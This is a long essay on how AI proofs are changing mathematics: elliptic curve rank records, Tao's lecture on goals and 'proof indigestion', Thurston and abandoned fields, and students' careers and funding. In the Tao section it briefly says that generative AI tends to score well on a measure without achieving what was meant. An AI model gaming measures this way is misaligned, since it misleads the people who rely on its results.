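Epoch AI had hoped that one of its open problems would force an AI to have a new idea. The problem is about elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists want to find the points on such a curve where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has such a point at (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at another such point, (129/100, 383/1000). You can get every other such point on this curve by drawing more lines through the points you have and reflecting points in the horizontal axis.

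The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points you need (Bischoff, 2026, *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*). The curve above has rank 1. The curve y² = x³ + 17 has rank 2 because you need two starting points, such as (−2, 3) and (2, 5). Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high ranks can go.

In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in 18 years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* requires a curve of rank at least 30. Such curves are so hard to construct that Epoch AI hoped an AI would need "a useful new idea" to find one. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell posted a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August and one of rank at least 31 three days later, both found with an internal version of Claude. Bischoff reports that they used a relatively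 simple prompt, though both know the field well.

The usual way to search for such curves goes back to André Néron's work in the 1950s. It starts with a family of curves that are certain to have several independent points, which saves a lot of searching. A simple family is y² = x³ − t²x + 1. For any t, the curve passes through (0, 1) and (t, 1). For every whole number t from 2 upwards, those points are independent, so the rank is at least 2. You then try a huge number of values of t in the hope that a few of the curves have extra independent points.

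In 2006 Elkies found a much better family, in which all but a few curves have rank at least 17. He published the formulas in August 2026 in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, along with ways to raise that minimum to 18 or 19. He used no AI, but news of the AI-assisted records prompted him to write up the work.

Ritik Jain and Samuel Li soon found more curves of rank at least 31, and then Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li set a new record with one of rank at least 32, according to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026). The number theory enthusiast theHigherGeometer (2026) posted that curve's equation on Mastodon on 17 October. Its coefficients A and B have 71 and 106 digits.

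Epoch AI has marked its problem as solved, but in its update it credits Claude with the curves and not with a new idea. The test accepts any curve with 30 independent points, whether the method is new or old. A solver that can solve the problem with a known method has no reason to invent another, so the record is weak evidence either way about whether Claude could invent one. It is also hard to use a problem as a test of originality, because you'd have to know in advance that no existing method could solve it.

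### What would settle it

AI also led mathematicians to a new question about elliptic curves. For each prime number p, you can count the solutions of a curve's equation when only remainders on division by p matter. Around 2022, researchers trained programs to predict the ranks of curves from these counts, and the programs did surprisingly well. When one of the researchers, Alexey Pozdnyakov, averaged the counts over thousands of curves to find out why, the averages rose and fell in waves that nobody had predicted. The researchers called the waves "murmurations", after the shapes that flocks of starlings make. When Quanta Magazine published *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), other number theorists were trying to explain them fully. AI's part in this was limited, since people noticed the pattern, named it and decided that it was worth explaining.

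The unit distance proof came closer to a new theory in one respect, because mathematicians took up the AI's idea and used a related technique against another Erdős conjecture. But this was a method rather than a theory, built from parts that number theorists already had.

A more convincing case would be a definition or question that an AI system proposed without hints, and that mathematicians outside the company that built it then used in their work on other problems. The company would have to publish all the prompts, because otherwise nobody could tell who had the idea. Even then, it might take years to find out whether the definition or question was any good.

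A quicker test would hide an existing theory from a model. Mikhail Gromov came up with sofic groups in 1999 while studying a question about cellular automata. Researchers could train a model only on mathematics from before that year, give it the same question and see whether it invented sofic groups or something as useful. They would need to keep every later text out of the training data, and there may not be enough older mathematics to train a strong model. But if the model succeeded, it would be hard to argue that it had only recombined what others had written about the theory.

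A limit on AI's ability to invent theories would be harder to demonstrate, because the next model could always exceed it. But if companies spent as much on finding new definitions as OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, and mathematicians were using none of them after several years, the doubters Williams met would have a much better case than they do now.

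## If AI could prove everything, what would mathematicians be for?

Some of the mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed doubted that AI would learn to invent theories as well as prove theorems. Even those who said it could denied that this would leave mathematics "solved".

That word suits games better. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that a game like chess, which must end and in which the players can see everything, has a best strategy for each side. Working out the right move in every position would solve chess. Bessis wrote his April essay on the "theorem economy" after hearing Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, call mathematics a closed system like chess or Go. But mathematics has no final position. Each answer raises new questions, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a program could list them, they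 can't settle every statement about whole numbers.

Gödel's theorem limits people as much as AI, though. It guarantees that some questions will stay unanswered, but it doesn't guarantee people a part in answering the rest. The mathematicians Williams met argued instead that people want more from mathematics than answers.

### Tao's lecture

Terence Tao made that argument most fully in his public lecture on 24 July, which he wrote up in August as *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He asked the audience to assume, whether or not they believed or liked it, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research at a reasonable cost. He then asked what mathematicians are trying to achieve.

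Tao compared this to a crisis in the early 20th century. Mathematicians had been reasoning about sets without saying exactly what a set was. In 1901, Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If it contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. Mathematicians had to write down rules they had taken for granted, and those rules later made it possible for computers to check proofs. Tao thinks mathematicians now need to write down their goals, and that they will be better off for it.

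His own list, which he calls partial, includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, building a community, creating things of lasting beauty, and training young mathematicians who will decide where the subject goes next.

In the past, progress towards one of these goals usually helped with the others. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University gave an example two days later on a panel at the congress, which became the podcast episode Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026). Pierre de Fermat claimed in the 17th century that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. By itself, the answer has almost no consequences. But people who tried to prove it in the 19th century ran into number systems where factorisation isn't unique. If you allow √−5 alongside the whole numbers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),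 and none of the four factors breaks down any further. The theory mathematicians built to deal with this became a subject in its own right, and OpenAI's model used it in May to disprove the unit distance conjecture. If an AI had produced an unreadable proof of Fermat's claim in 1840, it would have solved the problem but removed one of the reasons for building the theory.

Because the goals went together, mathematicians could use one, such as the number of problems solved, as a measure of the rest. Tao worries about Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He gives two reasons why AI makes this more likely. Generative AI is built to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it tends to do well on a measure without achieving what people wanted to measure. AI companies also benefit from achievements they can count and advertise. The first reason is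 weaker when a company publishes its proof in Lean, because looking right isn't enough to pass Lean's check, though a proof can pass without anyone understanding it.

### From a proof to a textbook

To show how much "solving problems" leaves unsaid, Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* starts with the simplest version of the goal and repairs it each time it fails. He ends up with five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
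2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn.

Someone who cares only about the first stage will produce a lot of wrong proofs. Mathematicians with public email addresses receive a steady stream of false proofs of famous conjectures. Verifying the proofs removes the wrong ones but leaves correct proofs that nobody understands. The catalogue of Erdős problems already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for.

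Tao thinks a proof can be too smooth, though clear writing helps. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one). Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. When Tao was young, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through papers like that one, and he later sought such papers out.

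Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. This is when mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and replace the first proof with the right one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of Abel's original argument about fifth-power equations, which people have essentially forgotten. Students now usually learn his theorem as a consequence of Galois's work.

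AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can write up, referee or absorb them. He calls this "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce and may work badly once proofs are abundant.

Tao's main suggestion is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified every step. He also wants authors to disclose the tools they used and trace the earlier work that a model drew on. He would let journals use AI to filter out incoherent or badly referenced papers, but not to replace human referees. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first with a proof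 and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking what others have found.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Tao said at the lecture that mathematicians were very close to having a verified proof of a major result that no human could understand and explain. Less than four months later, Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A few people had imagined this case. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) considered a million-line, incomprehensible AI proof of the hypothesis. He called an AI solution of any kind "distant science fiction", but suggested in a footnote that another AI might digest the proof for us. In April 2026 Bessis imagined a company producing a two-million-line Lean proof a year later, after spending a few billion dollars on computing. The real proof arrived after seven months, and its first version was more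 than eight times as long.

The proof probably fails Tao's test for now. Alpöge can presumably describe the main ideas, but Kevin Buzzard complains that mathematicians don't know why the theorem is true, which suggests that no one could give the talk yet. If journals refused to publish the proof until someone could, that would give people a reason to work on understanding it. But the rule would do harm if it also stopped people from posting their files. If Alpöge had kept the code to himself, Michael Rubinstein couldn't have checked it, and nobody else could have started looking for the ideas in it.

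It's also unclear how long proofs will stay in this state. Tao had a readable account of the Jacobian counterexample within two days. For the Navier–Stokes proof, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes Scott Armstrong's view that only the order has changed: people used to understand a proof before they had it, and now they will understand it a few weeks afterwards. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol published the first paper about the construction nine days after OpenAI's announcement. They used AI to decipher OpenAI's paper and checked the statements they extracted against the formal proof, but expressly didn't claim to have verified the construction themselves. This is quick progress, but not yet the understanding Armstrong predicted.

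Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks that people who value mathematics for finding out what is true, whether or not we can understand it, should welcome AI's ability to generate and confirm truths. On his view, the Riemann proof is already a success, even if no one understands it yet.

### Thurston and the field he emptied

Tao and Williams both draw on Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* for the opposite view. Thurston argued that mathematicians should start by asking how they "advance human understanding of mathematics" rather than how they prove theorems.

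In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they had little doubt that the theorem was true but wanted a proof they could understand. He noticed something similar in people new to computers, who might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

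He used the derivative to explain what understanding adds. You can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent line, as the speed of something moving, or as what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. The formal definition covers all of these, but a student who knows only the definition will miss things that are obvious to someone who can switch between the pictures.

Thurston also described what happened to his first subject, foliations, which divide a space into thin layers like the pages of a closed book. As a young mathematician he proved a series of dramatic theorems about them, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it.

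Understanding AI reports that the subfield died, which goes a little further than Thurston did. He wrote that few people still understood the subject as it was at its height, but that parts of it were thriving. He also thought that people had left while many interesting and approachable questions remained.

He blamed two things. His papers were hard to learn from because they relied on background he had picked up from other people and didn't have room to explain. He had also left too little for others to take credit for. He had assumed people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and prove their own theorems.

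Thurston worked differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He wrote notes that tried to convey his real thoughts, sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. Other mathematicians found their own proofs, and the field flourished. Grigori Perelman later proved Thurston's main conjecture about these spaces by a quite different method, much as Thurston had expected.

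This is one man's recollection, and the two fields differed in other ways too. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example, so he was partly defending himself. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they praised his essay but complained that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the published record. Lean now offers a very high standard of reliability, but it does not by itself provide what Thurston thought was missing.

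### Would AI empty a field too?

AI could explain proofs much better than Thurston could. He proved things faster than he could write them up. At a workshop in 1980, he found that some parts of a proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while for other parts it was the other way round. An AI could give each mathematician the version they needed, as many times as they asked.

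But nobody at the workshop could have followed some other parts of the proof in under an hour, because nobody yet had the right concepts. More patient explanation helps less with those parts. People have to spend months or years getting used to a new way of thinking, as they did in the seminars that worked through Thurston's notes. The participants most wanted to learn how he thought. Tao doubts that current AI can help much with that, because it is hard to see how the models find their proofs, and companies keep the details secret.

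Credit is a harder problem, because a good explanation leaves nothing for anyone else to prove. Thurston could choose to hold back some of his theorems, but a company that wants publicity has little reason to. Mathematicians who left foliations could move to another field, but AI can work on all fields at once.

At his last invited conference talk, Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the final slide. He never wrote down the proof, hoping a younger mathematician would do it. He later realised that even this brief claim had removed the incentive to write it.

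Bessis uses "theorem economy" to mean a system in which mathematicians create value by inventing concepts but earn their living by proving theorems. It worked because a hard theorem was good evidence that its author had a new idea. Mathematicians earned much less for explaining other people's work, which Bessis illustrates by quoting the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis thinks the system will collapse now that AI can produce theorems without new concepts.

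His best example concerns Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which won her a Fields Medal in 2022. The community around Mathlib, Lean's shared library, was partway through a multi-year project to put her proofs into Lean when the start-up Math Inc, which had drawn on their work, announced that its AI had finished the job in 200,000 lines of code. The code didn't provide the reusable definitions and lemmas that Mathlib's contributors still needed, but nobody would get much credit for going back to write them. Patrick Massot, one of the experts in the area, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". He advised young people to choose less shiny projects, just as an earlier generation was told to avoid foliations.

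This is only one incident, and it involved translating known proofs rather than finding new ones. But people seemed to lose their reason to continue before the useful work was done, as we would expect from Thurston's argument.

### A forgotten literature or a library with guides

Timothy Gowers fears that the whole subject could be forgotten, as some areas of mathematics already have been. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, published on 26 July, he imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers survive, but nobody knows what to do with them, and reviving the subject takes decades. He then imagines that nobody dies, but AI leaves people with no motivation to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, there might be vastly more mathematics on paper but "no corresponding community of human experts", and almost all of it would go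 unread, like the papers in the areas already forgotten.

Daniel Litt is more hopeful. The title of his essay refers to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. Litt imagines a better library, which Understanding AI describes as having a proof of every theorem and excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. Litt thinks a mathematician who walked in would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". They would ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or whatever conjecture obsessed them, and keep going until they understood the answer.

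Guides to Litt's library would matter more than the proofs on its shelves. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* explains that a program can already go through every possible proof in a fixed formal system, one by one, and will eventually reach a proof of anything provable there. Given enough time, it would write out something like Litt's library. The result would be useless because nobody could wait long enough for the proof they wanted, or pick out the ideas in it.

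Litt assumes that AI will give excellent explanations, and Gowers is willing to assume the same. Gowers thinks models are often good at explaining already and will presumably get much better. He even wonders whether a future ChatGPT could ask about your tastes and background and then write the ideal textbook for you. But he doubts that enough people will want to put in the effort to learn.

Litt takes that motivation for granted, but his visitor is already a mathematician, with years of training and a favourite conjecture. Gowers is asking who will walk into the library in 20 years. Both could be right if today's experts have a wonderful time but very few people replace them.

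An anecdote from Kontorovich suggests that AI will help some people learn and let others avoid it. He told the panel at the congress that his students' test scores now have two peaks, one for students who ask AI about things that confuse them and one for students who have it do their homework. He tells them that a forklift is the right way to load a truck but the wrong way to lift weights at the gym. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) describes the temptation for professionals. Getting lost in a problem in the shower or in a queue for coffee keeps many of them going, he writes, and it's hard to find the motivation when ChatGPT can give the answer in seconds.

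Gowers proposes changing who gets the credit. If one person gets an AI to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works out what the solution means and teaches it to everyone else, he thinks the second should get most of the credit. People would be grateful to that person, as they are to the author of a beautiful textbook. This might have saved Thurston's field, since there was plenty left to explain. But Gowers acknowledges that AI may learn to write the textbook too. And if everyone learns from a private tutor, they may lose the pleasure of having colleagues who know the same mathematics and want to discuss it.

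### Doing mathematics without being the best

Steven Strogatz, one of the panel's hosts, imagined that AI could solve problems, ask interesting questions and write better than any human author, and asked, "Will it still be fun for us to do math?"

Ravi Vakil didn't accept that AI could prove everything. He thought AI would improve at anything with enough training examples, but that good students learn to handle situations unlike any they've seen. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years.

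Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, was cautious about the premise but answered the question. When he arrived at graduate school, he met people far better than he was and thought, "I'm never gonna be as good at math as these people," but he was still happy to spend his life on mathematics. He sees research less as proving things than as exploring a landscape and working out how to tell colleagues an interesting story about it, with proofs as part of the story's grammar.

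Venkatesh's story shows that a person can be content without being the best, which is a good answer to the fear that nobody enjoys doing something a machine does better. People still play chess, even though computers are better at it. But Venkatesh's stronger classmates hadn't solved everything, and there were still jobs and discoveries for the others, so his story doesn't show whether people would be content with nothing new to find.

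Kontorovich gave the panel another reason to think people will keep a role. Even if AI asks its own questions, he said, someone has to tell it to start, "someone is paying the electric bill", and nothing will get done unless people value it. That's true, but it gives people a role as customers rather than as mathematicians. An engineer can pay for a theorem and use it without anyone understanding the proof.

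Bessis told Understanding AI that the old way of doing mathematics could not survive, but that "something will emerge" in its place. He couldn't say what, but he said people would still want to understand the world and mathematics. He makes the same point in his essay, noting that people go to the gym even though industrial robots are far stronger. He rejects the idea that mathematics will become a hobby like chess, because he thinks learning mathematics changes how people see everything else.

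### Avigad's objection

Jeremy Avigad is uncomfortable with this whole discussion. In his August essay, he objects that Tao's lecture and the panel focused too much on AI that proves theorems. He dislikes the idea that mathematicians have lost a central part of their work and can only "look for a meaningful residue". He points out that when you use a phone, you aren't competing with it to speak louder.

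Avigad would rather mathematicians worked on other kinds of AI. Some programs search for objects that satisfy a long list of constraints, and neural networks can find patterns in mathematical data, as they did with the murmurations of elliptic curves. He admits that these have been far less successful than models that prove theorems. But companies have spent vastly more on the theorem-proving models, and he thinks mathematicians are the only people likely to develop the alternatives properly.

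He also notes that mathematicians have despaired over their subject before. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel was so disgusted by an abstract new textbook that he compared its author to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden. Siegel feared that mathematics would perish by the end of the century. Mathematics survived, and the abstract style he hated is now normal.

People did the mathematics in Siegel's garden, though, and they also did the mathematics that replaced it. Avigad's programme is a good plan for as long as AI needs mathematicians to direct it. If AI could do everything, it could also run the searches, spot the patterns and design the next tools. Avigad is in effect arguing that mathematicians shouldn't plan around that possibility. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't explain what they would be for if it happened.

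### Who would pay for understanding?

Mathematicians don't all agree that understanding is their real product. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that the profession agrees on whether its purpose is to understand mathematics or discover new truths, or on whether it values the subject for its beauty or its usefulness. Even if mathematicians did agree that their product is understanding, they'd have to persuade other people to pay for it.

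It is also awkward for mathematicians to say that theorems were never the point just as machines become able to prove them, because mathematicians have judged one another by their theorems for generations. Bessis believes the claim but admits that it sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse". He can point out that Thurston was making the same argument decades ago, so mathematicians didn't invent it in response to AI. But a taxpayer could accept that they are sincere and still not want to fund them. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) says administrators are likely to conclude that they no longer need to pay people to understand proofs once machines can find and check them.

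Gowers would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for 40 years, but he finds it hard to argue that the world should do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of people get great pleasure from it. Venkatesh hopes mathematicians will embrace the side of their subject that resembles the humanities. He told the panel that mathematicians have presented themselves as scientists since the Second World War partly because science is where the money is.

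When an audience member pointed out that people in many other subjects also claim to sharpen minds and enrich lives, Vakil replied that mathematics is one of the biggest degree subjects at many universities because its habits of thought are so useful. That is a good reason to pay people to teach mathematics, but a weaker one to pay them to do research, unless students learn those habits much better from researchers.

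Tao's best practical argument for paying people to understand mathematics is that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory. AI learned from the textbooks and theories that people spent centuries reworking. Goldberg likewise wants to preserve the "human infrastructure" for understanding mathematics, partly because curiosity-driven research has often turned out to be useful. Someone also has to check that a verified proof proves the right theorem. These are good reasons to keep some experts for as long as AI can't do these jobs, but they don't determine how many.

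Avigad thinks the greatest danger is outside mathematics, where scientists and engineers might stop using it to understand what they are doing and ask AI instead. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), he described a choice between using AI to understand more and accepting its conclusions like an oracle's. Accepting them may be good enough for some purposes. Bessis thinks it would be entirely rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations that govern the hot gas in a fusion reactor, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two. He wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis, where he thinks understanding is the point, but a government is much more likely to pay for the reactor.

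## What could happen to students, jobs and funding?

People without permanent jobs have the most to lose if nobody will pay for mathematical understanding. Jeremy Avigad told Understanding AI that mathematicians early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. A student choosing a thesis topic has to guess what AI will do about four years ahead, while a tenured professor, whose job is very hard to take away, can wait and see.

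Baker describes both positions in his September post, which is mostly about uncertainty. He calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his stage. He has used it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams, and he would be thrilled to freeze things as they are. But he says students and researchers without tenure are "freaking out", which he finds understandable. He had trouble keeping up himself. One week he was about to write a post when he heard about a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the next week the Navier–Stokes news interrupted him again.

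### How students learn to do research

Research training usually works like this:

1. A supervisor finds an open problem that a beginner can probably solve, often a variation on something the supervisor has already proved.
2. The student works on it for months, goes down dead ends and gradually learns how to get out of them.
3. The student publishes the solution.
4. A university takes the paper as evidence of ability and offers the student a temporary research post, with harder problems to work on.

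AI interferes with every step. Richard Schwartz's First Proof problem about Möbius bands would have been a good starter problem for a student who knew his earlier work, but AI solved it in June. Supervisors now need problems that a beginner can solve but AI can't, and there are fewer of these with each new model.

Students can also lose the struggle that teaches them. Miek Messerschmidt, a senior lecturer at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it found the answer within 30 minutes. He told Allison (2026), in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*, that he was relieved not to go further down a dead end, but also disconcerted. Students may need the dead ends that an experienced researcher can skip with little loss. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who wrote that graduate students "need time and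 space to struggle" and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

Students could still work on problems that AI has already solved, just as undergraduates do exercises with answers at the back of the book. They might learn nearly as much if they could resist looking at the solution. But they would have trouble publishing the result, so they would have little to show an employer.

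Even a new result is weaker evidence of a person's ability than it used to be, because AI may have done much of the work. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it AI did. He agrees, but notes that hiring and tenure committees have relied on journals to judge who is good. In August, an Anthropic employee got a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis by telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and then to "keep going". This was one of several recent breakthroughs by people without a formal background in mathematics, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*.

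### Could good problems run out?

Terence Tao thinks people are using up the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". In a September comment that Willison (2026) quoted, Tao added that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project has reached its potential. Researchers might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science.

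Pure mathematicians mostly pose problems because attempts to solve them develop the field, as attempts to prove Fermat's claim did. In a passage Baker quotes, Tao warns that the field could end up worse off if AI solves a problem too early, especially if nobody can see how it reached the answer.

Secrecy would probably hurt students most. Many find problems through talks, conversations and published lists. If mathematicians kept their ideas private, students with well-connected supervisors would still hear about them, but other students wouldn't. Sharing an idea is also risky for a student who needs a year to solve a problem, because a company whose agents proved the Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours could solve it first.

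Baker doesn't expect mathematics to run out of questions. He has dozens of problems in his notebooks that public models can't solve, and he thinks he could easily come up with harder ones if the models solved those. The October release supports his view, since OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on fewer than a tenth of them. But harder problems are no use to beginners, so students could still have too few to work on even if mathematics has plenty.

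AI's results can also create work for people. The non-sofic group that OpenAI's model constructed in August bridged a gap between 2016 and 2019 papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. The pair quickly published another paper that simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts came from people engaging with the proof, not from the AI. Students might learn a lot from work like this, though few would have Kun and Thom's advantage of having written the earlier papers.

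### Judging people by more than their papers

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of MIT's mathematics department, ask the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which people build careers on their publications and on being first. They want universities to judge job candidates through sustained mathematical contact, in talks, discussions and joint work, rather than by papers alone. Graduate education would also rely more on this kind of contact, including oral examinations and mentoring. They also outline a research lab where people think about problems together and carefully check what AI produces. They respect mathematicians who choose not to use AI, whom they call "AI-vegan".

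An oral examination is a good way to find out whether someone understands a proof. A candidate who has copied it from an AI will struggle when an examiner removes one of the assumptions and asks what goes wrong. But talking to candidates takes much longer than reading their publication lists, and a department may get hundreds of applications for one post. It would have to decide whom to examine, perhaps by trusting recommendations from people its members know, which would favour students of famous supervisors. Long discussions also favour people who think quickly aloud.

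A fairer way of choosing people doesn't create more jobs, but Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect continued demand for mathematicians. The best are about teaching and existing endowments. Universities change slowly, and students still come to lectures even though excellent texts and recordings have been online for years. Donors have also endowed some positions for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't use those funds for anything else. Baker also points to teaching, saying that most universities employ many mathematicians mainly because many undergraduates take mathematics courses. He expects good teaching and clear writing to count for more, and thinks research ability alone won't be enough.

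All this is more reassuring for people who already have jobs. A department can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing professors who retire, and the whole loss then falls on people looking for their first permanent post.

Etingof and Gerovitch also point out that mathematicians who leave academia after a doctorate have had excellent job prospects because of their analytical skills. This may not last, because an AI better than mathematicians at research could probably do much of the analytical work that other employers hire them for.

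### The meeting at OpenAI

In early August about 40 people, including leading mathematicians, spent a day at OpenAI's San Francisco offices discussing what would be left for human experts. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the organisers, told The Washington Post that the aim was to talk about education and research on the assumption that AI will at some point be "robustly superhuman" at research-level mathematics. The organisers had planned the meeting for months, but it came shortly after OpenAI released its ten results.

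Daniel Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", about whether anyone would still employ mathematicians. In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and their expertise disappears, much as Timothy Gowers fears. Litt considers this unlikely but thinks mathematicians urgently need to adapt. His hopeful essay about a library of proofs addressed a different question, what a mathematician would want to do there.

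Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who also helped organise the meeting, said people discussed other futures. Mathematics could become more like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work together on one problem. It could become more like physics, with people putting immense resources into the hardest problems and using AI models as physicists now use particle accelerators. Or it could become like running a museum, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. Bubeck also said mathematicians might move into AI safety.

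These futures would be very different for a student. A project with hundreds of people has small jobs for beginners, although an employer might struggle to tell who did what. If mathematics came to resemble physics, a student's prospects would depend on access to the machines. Baker already worries that expensive and unequally shared computing will determine who can do cutting-edge research. If mathematicians became more like museum curators, the field wouldn't need many of them. It would still have to find a way to train them, because picking out the important discoveries requires knowing a lot of mathematics.

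OpenAI isn't a neutral host, since it sells the technology and benefits when experts take superhuman AI as their starting point. But it didn't invite only enthusiasts. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, one of the organisers of the Leiden Declaration, attended and told The Washington Post that mathematics is about understanding results, not just proving them. Tsimerman said mathematicians had no consensus about what they wanted. Drew Sutherland of MIT, who also took part, thinks mathematicians may be "the canaries in the coal mine" for other fields. If he is right, moving to another profession may not protect a young mathematician for long.

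### Are people leaving already?

Tsimerman's move to OpenAI is the best-known departure. One mathematics professor told Allison off the record that it was "a dick move". Etingof and Gerovitch write that some young people are having second thoughts about going into mathematics. These are anecdotes, and Williams gives no figures on graduate applications, hiring or departures to AI companies.

Enrolment figures for 2026 wouldn't show much yet anyway, because most students who began a doctorate in the United States this autumn applied the previous winter, months before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. Later figures may be hard to interpret too, because American policy on foreign students also affects them. Around half of the people who earned American doctorates in computer science and mathematics in 2024 and had confirmed plans for afterwards held temporary visas. That figure comes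 from *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a White House report whose author considers the country too reliant on foreign students.

### The White House report

Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Williams to this report as an example of rhetoric that could lead to cuts if the public comes to believe that AI can replace mathematicians. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published it on 21 July, two days before the congress opened. He presents it as a successor to the 1945 report by Vannevar Bush that led to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the mathematical research at American universities.

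Kratsios writes that American science has become dependent on "a narrow set of legacy institutions" and should "prioritize the individual scientist" over them. He wants more fellowships that students can take from one university to another, longer grants for exceptional researchers, and "golden tickets" that let one reviewer champion a proposal the rest of a panel might reject. He doesn't propose to stop funding universities, but he wants the government to fund more research organisations outside them and to limit the overheads they charge on grants.

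He makes a reasonable case that the present system wastes researchers' time. He cites a study in which they spent nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. The average age of scientists leading their first project for the National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008. His remedies would be familiar to many people who study science funding, and according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?*, the report brings together many of their leading ideas. Portable fellowships and longer grants could help young mathematicians in particular, by giving them more time to recover if AI solved their first problem.

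But much of his evidence that progress has slowed comes from medicine, farming and computer chips. His table of what different institutions do best also supports keeping mathematics in universities. He rates them as well suited to curiosity-driven research and training, which are most of what academic mathematicians do.

Some critics think Kratsios wants to do much more than he proposes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Physics World that he and President Trump "want to destroy universities". The text alone doesn't support that, but critics are also judging the administration by how it has treated grants. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a hearing the day after the report came out, where Democrats complained of major disruption to research grants and asked whether Kratsios's office was overriding the NSF's decisions. Kratsios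 denied that his office reviewed individual NSF grants.

The last chapter uses mathematics as an example of how AI could change science when people can check its results. Kratsios describes two attempts to put known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. In the first, experts spent nearly two years on a single recent result. The second was on the prime number theorem, a 19th-century result about roughly how many primes are below a given number. More than 20 people worked on it for 18 months and got stuck. In September 2025, a start-up used AI to finish it in three weeks. Kratsios repeats a suggestion that mathematicians may become "architects of industrialized systems rather than solo artisans". He thinks the profession could grow to include people who design proof strategies and people who direct AI tools.

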